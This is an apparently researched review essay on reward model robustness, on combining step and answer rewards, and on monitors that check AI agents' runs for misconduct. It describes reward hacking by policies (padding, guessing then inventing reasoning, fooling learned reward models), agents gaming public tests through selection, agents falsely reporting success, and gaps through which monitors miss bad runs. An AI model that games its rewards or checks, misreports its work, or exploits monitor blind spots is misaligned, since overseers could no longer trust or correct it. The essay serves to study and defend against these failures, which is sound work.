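Image defences compare copies at several sizes because a picture of a cat still shows a cat when shrunk. Rewording is a similar change for text, since a good answer should still be good in other words. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test reward models. It applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The transformations should not change which answer is better.

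Some transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the prompt with a letter-shift cipher. Others imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, typos, and letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. The table shows ranking accuracy before and after six of the transformations for three of the ten models tested; guessing would score 50%.

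| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks added | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" after each line of correct code, "good" after wrong code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |
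| The other answer's code added after each answer, where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 80% → 49% | 99% → 49% |

In RewardBench's maths problems, the better answer always puts its result in a box and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading, and the models had evidently come to favour the box. The code results are more dramatic but come from a slightly less fair test, because a comment that calls correct code bad is designed to mislead. Paraphrasing is the most relevant test here, and it lowered these three models' accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. Faulty paraphrases may account for some of that drop, since Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Noise doesn't always lower accuracy, as one other model improved from 75% to 81% when they added typos.

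RLHF uses the scores themselves, so looking only at rankings understates the problem. Some transformations left the order of the two answers mostly intact but changed their scores a lot. A policy trained on such scores gets different rewards for the same content depending on the wording.

### Adding agreement to the training loss

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. They used data in which people had rated single answers, so the basic loss is a squared error instead of the pairwise loss above. For an answer y with human rating s and a machine-made paraphrase ỹ, they minimized

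$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\bigr)^2$$

with α = 10. They also tried a simpler approach that treats the paraphrase as one more training example with the same rating. A little algebra, which isn't in the paper, gives the relation between the two. If m is the average of the two scores and d is the gap between them, the loss for the simpler approach is

$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\bigl(r(x,\tilde y)-s\bigr)^2=2(m-s)^2+\tfrac12 d^2$$

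So adding paraphrases as ordinary data already penalizes disagreement, but with a weight of ½ instead of 10.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Agreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
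| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Each cell gives accuracy on the original text, then average accuracy after transformation. The agreement term cut the drop on difficult chat roughly in half, from 16.6 points to 8.7, a result Wu and colleagues emphasize, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety, accuracy after transformation fell from 75.3% to 73.1%, so the smaller drop there isn't a gain. The improvements of 3 to 4 points on transformed text in the other categories are a better measure of what the method achieved.

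Training on paraphrases also helped with quite different changes, such as typos and misleading instructions. On difficult chat, however, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 points to 6.4), while the average drop from the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. This is odd, because paraphrasing should have improved most if the model had mainly learned which texts mean the same thing. The model may instead have learned to be less sensitive to text in general, which would also explain why it lost accuracy on the originals.

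Other groups now use reWordBench too. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses it to compare its training method with earlier ones.

### Small changes that should change the score

An earlier study, *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used "consistency" for nearly the opposite requirement. It tested whether reward models could tell apart prompts that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in the subtractive colour model and the second asks for those in the additive model. For each prompt, the reward model should score the correct answer above the answer to the other prompt.

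Reward models built on LLaMA-7B did so 53.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The human score was 82.8%, but it came from three of the researchers working on 100 examples. The same models scored 75.6% on ordinary preference tests, so those tests had not revealed the weakness. Two fixes that required few extra resources, one of which replaced words with synonyms during training, raised the result only to 57.3%. Training on pairs of similar prompts raised it to 64.2%.

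Unlike Wu and colleagues, they also ran full reinforcement learning. The policy that used the reward model trained on similar prompts scored 3.89 out of 10 on single-turn questions in MT-Bench, a test graded by GPT-4, and 3.18 on multi-turn questions. A policy trained the standard way scored 3.44 and 2.39. Human raters found the first policy's answers more useful (57.8% against 50.9%) but hardly more factual (50.0% against 49.1%). The gains are good evidence that a reward model's failure to follow the prompt gets passed on to the policy.

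A good reward model needs to score reworded answers alike and still detect changes in meaning, and these two goals can conflict. Replacing "subtractive" with "additive" is a smaller edit than most paraphrases, but it changes the right answer. A model that learns to disregard small changes in wording could miss this change.

### Consistent mistakes

The agreement term doesn't use human ratings. It is zero for a reward model that gives every answer the same score, and also for one that overrates a terrible answer equally in all its wordings. If a policy finds that answer, the term only ensures that its paraphrases score highly too. The term also spreads corrections, so once a rater marks the answer down, the scores of its paraphrases should also fall.

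An image attacker with a fixed perturbation budget has to stay near an example that a person has judged. A policy doesn't, so training can move it from one group of equivalent answers to another that the reward model gets wrong.

Scores for robot behaviour can be stable when the instruction is reworded but still be inaccurate. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images and text to rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5. They kept the recorded behaviour fixed, reworded the instruction, and counted how often one wording led to a failing score (1 or 2) and another to a passing one (4 or 5). Replacing words with synonyms caused this for 5.1% of recordings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. But Claude's average score was off by 1.0 points and Gemini's by only 0.7.

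Claude's errors may be less harmful than they look, because a model that scores every robot too low by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Of the eleven models tested, Claude did best at picking the best of 20 recordings. Models that contradicted themselves more also tended to choose worse (a correlation of 0.88), though a generally better model would probably do well on both.

Jeung and colleagues also trained a small model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across wordings. On the most demanding rewordings, contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7% of recordings, and the average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37. They compared the model only with its untrained version, so how much the penalty itself helped is unclear. A similar-sized model that another group trained on robot recordings had contradictions on 8.6% of recordings and an average error of 0.46, which suggests that ordinary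 training accounts for most of the gain.

### Searching for errors instead of listing them

Paraphrase training covers the changes that a designer thought of. The alternative is adversarial training, in which a search finds the errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack a reward model r₁, with a second reward model r₂ as a rough check on quality. The attacker's own reward was

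$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y)&\text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here T(x) is the average score that r₁ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, and C is a constant large enough that the second case is always worse. With λ well above 1, the attacker looks for answers that r₁ rates above average and r₂ rates very low.

The attack worked on leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of the sampled attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% on a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation. Paraphrase training probably wouldn't fix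 the first two failures, because those answers aren't rewordings of good ones.

Bukharin and colleagues compared a trained attacker with attacks that only reworded text, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. They counted an attack as a strict success if the target model scored an answer above average and the stronger model scored it near the bottom. The trained attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while swapping in synonyms and rewriting answers in styles such as biblical prose never succeeded. This suggests that unstable scores for equivalent wordings, though common, are not the main weakness a strongly optimized policy would exploit.

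Their remedy, Adv-RM, adds about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. That result covers only this attack, but they also tested the reward model by training policies against it. With realistic data, the policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Standard runs peaked after about 80 steps, so Adv-RM added perhaps 80 to 160 more. The process took three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

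Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generated answers that a reward model misjudges, without training an attacker. Their method, REFORM, writes an answer one token at a time, choosing from the tokens that a well-behaved model rates as likely those that the reward model scores poorly. The result is often a good answer with an unfairly low score. To produce bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a model trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that the reward model scores well. Pathmanathan and Huang made such variants for 5% of the training pairs and added those that the reward model ranked wrongly to the training data.

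The retrained model usually lost less accuracy when test answers contained padding, repetition or misspellings, though it did slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Pathmanathan and Huang say they don't claim robustness across differently styled paraphrases.

### Reward model ensembles

Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, either by averaging or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that this slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. The models usually learn from the same preferences, so they can make the same mistakes. If three models all give a bad answer a score of 3, their average is 3 and the penalty for disagreement is zero.

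Disagreement between reward models can still help detect bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in the random order of their data. On ordinary answers, the gap between their scores had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On the attacker's answers, the correlation was −0.70, so large gaps indicated bad answers. An ensemble that used the lowest score would have rejected many of these. But a policy trained against that ensemble would be rewarded for answers that every member overrates, and Adv-RM can't find those either, because its attacker needs two models that disagree.

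### How hard policies have pushed

The studies differ a lot in how strongly they optimized against their improved reward models.

| Study | What the reward model learned | Optimization against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Score paraphrased answers alike | Best of 64 answers; one round of training on answers chosen this way |
| Jeung and colleagues | Score a robot alike under reworded instructions | None |
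| Shen and colleagues | Tell similar prompts apart | Reinforcement learning, with only the finished policies compared |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Reject an attacker's answers | Reinforcement learning, with two to three times the usual useful steps |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Correct its own misjudged answers | Best of 16 answers; reinforcement learning, stopped early; training on pairs it had labelled |

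None of these studies used reinforcement learning against a reward model trained to score paraphrases alike. Wu and colleagues found that their reward model chose better answers than a standard one, winning up to 59% of comparisons judged by a language model. Among answers of similar length, it won 57% to 58% of comparisons for best-of-64 selection and 52% after the round of training. With at most about 250 comparisons in each test, 52% can't be distinguished from a tie.

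Picking the best of 64 is also a weak test. It can make any particular answer at most 64 times as common as before, so an error that affects one answer in a million will appear in at most one selected answer in about 15,600. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If β is 0.1, an error that adds 2 points to a bad answer's score makes it e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times more common relative to an otherwise equal answer. Training normally stops long before it reaches that policy, but every step moves toward it.

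A direct test would be to train one policy against a standard reward model, one against a reward model trained with paraphrases as extra data, and one against a reward model trained with the agreement term. Human raters would score the policies' answers at regular intervals until all three policies got worse. Running the Adv-RM attacker on the same three reward models would take fewer resources, and would show whether agreement across wordings makes errors rarer or only changes which errors the policy can find.

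## Combining rewards for single steps and whole answers

A teacher can mark a maths solution line by line or look only at the final answer. A reward for a language model can use either level of description. An outcome reward gives one score to the whole answer. A process reward scores each step separately, based on the problem and everything written up to that point. Rewarding only solutions that do well at both levels is a form of cross-level consistency.

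Outcome rewards can come from a learned model, which predicts how good an answer is without knowing the right one, or from a check that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs a program against tests. Process rewards usually come from a learned model, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two ways of labelling its training data. Some labels record whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from that step. A model trained on the second kind is largely predicting the outcome, so its agreement with a learned outcome model is weaker evidence than it looks.

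Step scores are attractive because answer checks give little guidance on hard problems. Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Answer i then gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the rewards teach the policy nothing. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time will produce eight failures in a row on 66% of its tries. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward at all on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a standard collection of maths problems. After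 one pass of GRPO through the data, the figure was still 39.9%.

### Which level is easier to hack

In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rate outcome reward models as the hardest to hack, ahead of process reward models and hand-written rules. They argue that outcome models rely on verification against the truth. This is true of an answer check but not of a learned outcome model, which an optimizer can fool like any other reward model. An answer check is also usually a hand-written rule, the kind of reward they rate lowest.

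They support the ranking with a measurement on PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions with human labels for each step. The standard deviation of length was 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions, which they take as a sign that step scores are noisier and easier to raise with padding. The evidence is weak because the spread of lengths in a fixed dataset doesn't show how a model's score responds to length.

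Liu and colleagues distinguish answer checks from learned scores. They conclude that step scores are often better for choosing among finished answers, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. They warn that step scores can lead to severe reward hacking in this setting, possibly because step models are trained on too few labelled steps.

Agrawal and colleagues multiplied a step model's scores together and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the product alone. The product rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, ended at 14.2%, compared with 39.8% for training on the answer check. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and certain recurring stylistic words. The damage was smaller in other settings. With a different step model, the same method reached 36.2%,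 and a policy with 7 billion parameters lost less than a point. They trained only a small set of added weights in the larger policy, which may have limited how much it could change. Since the comparison is with an answer check, it doesn't settle whether learned step scores are easier to hack than learned outcome scores.

Answer checks have a different weakness. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding only the final answer encourages a model to guess and then make up the reasoning. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they trained a model on multiple-choice law exam questions. Its accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option, from 7% to 31%.

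### Using step scores only when every answer fails

VeriGate, the method from Agrawal and colleagues, gives the answer check priority. If some answers in a group pass and others fail, training is ordinary GRPO and the step model plays no part. If all pass, there is no update. Only if all fail does the method turn to the step scores. Let s_{i,k} be the score of step k in answer i, which has S_i steps. Every token in step j then gets the advantage

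$$A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c},\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i}s_{i,k}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all steps in the group. The sum c gives a step credit for what follows it, so a promising start that leads nowhere earns less than one that leads to more good steps.

The table gives accuracy for the smaller policy. The averages cover all six test sets and are calculated from the published scores.

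| Training reward | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every prompt | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

Restricting the step model to groups in which every answer failed raised the average for the simple product from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's more careful treatment of the steps added about one point. The gains over the answer check are modest. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20%, but that is the average of the percentage gains on the separate tests, and average accuracy rose by 3 points. For the larger policy they report 12%, most of which comes from solving one more problem out of 30 on a single test. At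 the smaller size, Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no step model, scored 44.4% on MATH-500, which was better than VeriGate.

They also prove that multiplying all the c values for a prompt by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged. A policy therefore gains nothing from a trick that shifts every c by the same amount. But a trick that adds b to every step score raises c_{i,j} by b(S_i − j + 1), which is larger in longer answers. For example, if every step in two wrong answers scores 0.5, the first step has c = 2 in a four-step answer and c = 4 in an eight-step one. A policy may therefore still gain by padding its answers with extra steps.

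VeriGate relies on the step model for the hardest prompts, where Agrawal and colleagues found the model's scores least accurate. Once the policy gets even one answer right, the answer check normally determines the reward again, which limits the effect of inaccurate step scores. But if the policy learns to write convincing steps that never reach the right answer, the step model continues to determine the reward for that prompt. In their tests, VeriGate produced far fewer wrong answers with high step scores than training on the product, so the problem seems limited at the amount of training they used.

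### Rewarding reasoning that matches the answer

CLARITY checks whether the reasoning and the final choice agree. A second language model reads only the reasoning and lists the options that the reasoning supports. CLARITY penalizes the policy if this list differs from the policy's final choice, or if the second model can't find a clear judgment. The second model only has to recognize statements such as "option B is invalid", so it doesn't need to know any law or medicine.

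In the first stage of training, which covers 500 questions, the policy is rewarded for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. This makes the reasoning easy to check. The second stage instead rewards correct answers and consistency. Lin and colleagues also made new questions by splitting easy ones into separate statements and regrouping them. The table gives averages over law and medicine for a policy with 7 billion parameters, checked by a model of the same size.

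| Training | Right answer | Reasoning matches answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| The 7B model penalizes any error it finds | 57.8% | 82.3% | 51.1% |
| Regrouped questions only | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Two-stage consistency training only | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| CLARITY (both) | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The 7.5-point improvement that Lin and colleagues emphasize is in the last column. The share of right answers barely changed, and consistency training on its own lowered it slightly. A small model was evidently better suited to comparing reasoning with an answer than to judging the reasoning itself. The improvement may go slightly beyond tidier explanations, since legal and medical experts rated the reasoning and conclusions of 50 responses in each field at 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, up from 3.3.

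But checking whether an answer matched its reasoning caught far fewer mistakes once the policy had trained for consistency. On law questions, 42% of wrong answers contradicted their own reasoning after ordinary training, compared with 9% after CLARITY. The policy got about as many questions wrong as before, but more of its mistakes now came with reasoning that supported them.

The method also fails if the checking model is too small. The 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94% of the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, found, while checkers with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters caught 40% and 21%. When Lin and colleagues trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker, the policy drifted towards simple, superficial reasoning that the checker could easily read. The same happened with the 7-billion-parameter checker if they skipped the first stage. The policy could avoid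 contradictions most easily by writing little, so responses became much shorter and increasingly gave one general argument instead of discussing the options, even on questions that needed detailed analysis.

### What happens when two rewards are added

Instead of giving one level priority, a designer could simply add the rewards. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this can defeat the more important one. Their model has a primary reward that is hard to earn, such as correctness, and an easy auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. On a given prompt the policy chooses among three ways of answering, one of which earns nothing. The other two are

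- an auxiliary-seeking style, which always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one too with probability η
- a primary-seeking style, which earns both with probability η, and otherwise earns the primary reward with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time

They call η the compatibility of the rewards and ρ the primary success rate. The theorem covers every symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning one that gives the same score for either reward alone. The rule must also give a higher score for one reward than for none, and at least as high a score for both as for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO moves the policy entirely to the auxiliary-seeking style, whatever mixture it starts from. The proof uses the average update at each step and leaves out sampling randomness.

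The reason is a gap in expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{auxiliary-seeking}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{primary-seeking}]=(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,v$$

where v is the value of earning one reward instead of none. Take η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a simple sum with v = 1. The auxiliary-seeking style earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.10. The primary-seeking style earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and the auxiliary one with probability 0.1, for a total of 1.01. The difference is 0.09, as the formula gives. This small advantage is enough to win in the end, although the winning style is correct only 10% of the time and the losing one 91%.

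It can take a long time, though. In a calculation with these values, the policy began with 45% primary-seeking and 5% auxiliary-seeking answers. It first moved towards primary-seeking answers, then reversed, and took 10,235 updates to become 99% auxiliary-seeking. The pull is stronger when the primary reward is harder to earn. With ρ = 0.5, for example, the gap is 0.45.

### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

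Li and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG, which makes the auxiliary reward depend on the primary one:

$$R_{\text{TAG}}=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary one, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a correct long answer gets a reward of 0.5, a correct short one gets 1, and any wrong answer gets 0. They prove that in the same model this moves the policy entirely to the primary-seeking style if ρ is above zero and η is below 1.

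TAG chooses the primary reward automatically. It first trains a copy of the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps, then picks the reward that changed the policy least. The reasoning is that an exploitable reward tends to pull the policy into strange behaviour it almost never showed before. This method picked correctness in every setting tested, but a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward.

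The experiments tested several rules on maths problems with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One auxiliary reward was given for answers under 200 tokens. The other imitated a faulty grader and was given for any negative final answer, though the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. The score is pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

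| Reward rule | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Mean length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

When the two rewards were added together, the policy stopped reasoning and guessed a number. TAG scored 5 points lower than training on correctness alone but shortened the answers by 44%.

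Reducing the auxiliary reward's weight didn't reliably help. It worked for negative answers in this model but failed in a smaller one. The cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When no answer to a prompt is correct, reducing the weight shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so a small weight has the same effect as a large one. For example, if two of eight wrong answers are short, their advantage is 1.73 whether brevity earns 1 point or 0.1.

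### Sums and minimums across levels

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were for brevity, negative answers and fast programs. None scored the steps of a solution, so applying the theorem to checks at several levels is an inference. It seems reasonable if the answer check is the primary reward and the step scores are the auxiliary one. The VeriGate experiments show that good step scores can be easier to earn than correct answers. On hard prompts, the policy trained on the product of step scores raised that product to 0.51 on average, while only 1.7% of its answers were correct. Adding the step and answer rewards would reward the policy for continuing this way. Averaging them has the same problem, and CrossMax was meant to fix a similar weakness in image ensembles.

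Adding reward levels could make things worse if one kind of bad answer satisfies several of them. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, and it learned to always give short negative answers. Its accuracy was 1.8%, compared to 45.2% with TAG.

However, Liu and colleagues cite studies in which adding step scores to an answer check improved accuracy in maths. Agrawal and colleagues added the answer check to every step score at several weights and found no consistent benefit and some losses, but they don't describe a collapse. High compatibility could explain this. If good steps usually lead to right answers, η might be 0.9, and with ρ = 0.9 the gap is only 0.01. Training would normally stop long before such a small gap mattered. But η can fall during training, as the policy finds steps that the step model scores highly but that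 don't help solve the problem.

The natural alternative is to take the minimum, so that an answer is only as good as its worst level. This falls outside the theorem, because satisfying one level alone earns nothing. The expected rewards for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 show what it changes:

| Rule | Primary-seeking style | Auxiliary-seeking style |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
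| TAG with λ = 1 | 0.505 | 0.10 |

The minimum removes the advantage of the auxiliary-seeking style but gives the primary-seeking style no advantage either. Both are rewarded only when they earn both rewards, which they do equally often, so whichever is more common at the start takes over. This may be part of why the minimum did so badly in the experiments. With the brevity reward, a long correct answer earned nothing, while a bare guess earned the full reward when it was right, which was about a fifth of the time. However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the minimum and a limit of 128 tokens, learned to reason briefly and kept more than half of its answers correct. It did better when trained on correctness alone.

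The minimum also makes rewards sparse. Suppose there are five levels and an answer has an independent 50% chance of passing each. Only 3% of answers pass all five, and in 78% of groups of eight, no answer does. Those groups give GRPO no learning signal, which is the problem step scores were meant to solve.

Some methods score a solution by its lowest step score. PURE, described by Zheng and colleagues, does this because its designers found that adding up step scores encourages reward hacking. Taking the minimum stops padding from raising the score, but it can't correct a step model that overrates every step. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the minimum is never lower than the product, so the wrong answers that earned a high product in the VeriGate experiments would also have a high minimum. Taking the minimum across levels has the same limitation if the step model and the outcome model share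 an error, as members of a reward model ensemble often do. Wang and colleagues add that a policy and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other, so retraining the models at both levels may not stop them from sharing errors.

When a reliable answer check exists, a version of TAG that rewards good steps only in correct answers looks like the safer way to combine step and answer rewards. It would still give full reward to a lucky guess with convincing steps, and it would provide no training signal when every answer in a group fails. VeriGate does provide a signal for those groups, but only by rewarding steps in wrong answers, which TAG does not allow. Essays, advice and most other open-ended work have no answer to check, so the primary reward would also be a learned score, and the policy could receive the step bonus on any bad answer that this score overrates.

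## Monitors that read single actions, whole runs and internal layers

Step scores and answer checks grade a model's work during training. Once the model runs as an agent, editing files and operating websites for hundreds of steps, a monitor has to check the record of the run for misconduct. The monitor's designer has to decide how much of that record to examine at once.

The smallest unit is a single action, such as one command or click. A monitor that reads single actions can stop one before it takes effect, but has little context. The next level is a summary. In *Hodoscope* (2026), a language model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out project-specific details, so similar actions in different projects get nearly the same description. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*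 (2026) work on whole runs. They receive the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results, but not the agent's reasoning, and give the run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

Some monitors use two levels together. Before each action, the monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) updates a graph of individual actions and a shorter sequence of problem-solving phases, and uses fixed rules to check for signs that the agent is going off course. Activation probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal layers instead of its text.

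### Misconduct that no single program shows

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Prasad, Anto and colleagues tested seven AI agents on three small machine-learning problems. Each has a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one problem, the data are random noise and the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can be expected to get more than 50% right. An agent can still raise its public score by trying many programs and keeping the one that scores highest by chance.

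The smallest version has 20 public test examples. A program that guesses at random has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, but the best of 50 such programs has a 65% chance. The sequence of attempts shows that the score came from selection, even if none of the 50 programs contains anything suspicious.

Two language models judged the record of each run. On the coin-flip problem, they agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, all based on evidence from the whole run rather than on directly visible code. In these cases, the steps the judges cited covered a median of 52% of the run, compared with 31% for agreed cases across all three problems.

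Prasad and colleagues caution that this shows where the judges found their evidence, not how likely a human monitor would be to notice. The result also depends partly on the judges' instructions, which let them count a program with clean code as reward hacking if its advantage disappeared on the hidden test. The judges saw the hidden scores, which an ordinary monitor wouldn't have. Even with those scores, they agreed least on the coin-flip problem, where one flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%. So reading the code alone was not enough here, but a monitor that reads whole runs could still miss a lot.

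### Summaries of summaries

Some harm is visible only across many separate conversations. A user who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic faced this problem when it launched a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's solution.

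A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a second step can summarize a user's activity as a whole, assign it a level of harm and cite representative interactions for a person to check. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

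Staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, and Sumers and colleagues don't report what share of misuse the system caught or how often it raised false alarms. Their check on the second step was better at finding false alarms than misses, because reviewers read the overall summary first and looked at the cited interactions only if the summary seemed to show a violation.

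In an outside test reported in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), hierarchical summarization caught more harmful tasks than a monitor that read the agent's actions and written reasoning. The gain was larger with the newer of two monitoring models.

### What several verdicts are worth together

Suppose three levels each miss 10% of bad runs and falsely flag 1% of good ones. If a run passes only when all three clear it, which is cross-level consistency applied to monitoring, the system misses a bad run only when every level does. With independent errors, that happens 0.1% of the time. If all three levels miss the same runs, it happens 10% of the time, and the extra levels add nothing. Other rules trade misses against false alarms differently:

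| The system flags a run if | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any level flags it | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two levels flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three levels flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

The errors of real monitors fall between independence and complete overlap, and a few hard cases can account for most of the bad runs that every level misses. If each level misses 10% of bad runs, but 5% of bad runs fool all three levels and the remaining errors are independent, the three together miss about 5%.

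*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measures this overlap for AI reviewers looking for 150 known errors. Two reviews by different models found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, for a total of 85 (56.7%). If the reviews had been independent, so that their miss rates could be multiplied, they would have found about 96. Two reviews by the same model found fewer errors, 64 in total (42.7%). Both totals were the highest from repeated runs. The lowest were 44.7% for different models and 30.0% for the same model. Requiring the two different models to agree would have kept only 35 of the 150 errors.

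Monitors at different levels can also differ greatly in quality. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false successes, where an agent reports finishing a task it hasn't finished. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a fast detector based on the structure of the run caught 72% of false successes, while the best language-model judge caught 13%, hardly better than flagging runs at random. The two methods caught partly different cases, but a weighted combination raised the AUC only from 83.4% to 85.5%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

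False alarms are the main drawback of flagging a run whenever a monitor at any level detects a problem. If 100 runs in a million are bad, a 3% false-alarm rate means people must check about 30,000 good runs to find them. Developers therefore often put monitors in sequence, so that each stage examines only what the previous one flagged. A bad run is then caught only if every stage flags it, as in the last row of the table. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer.

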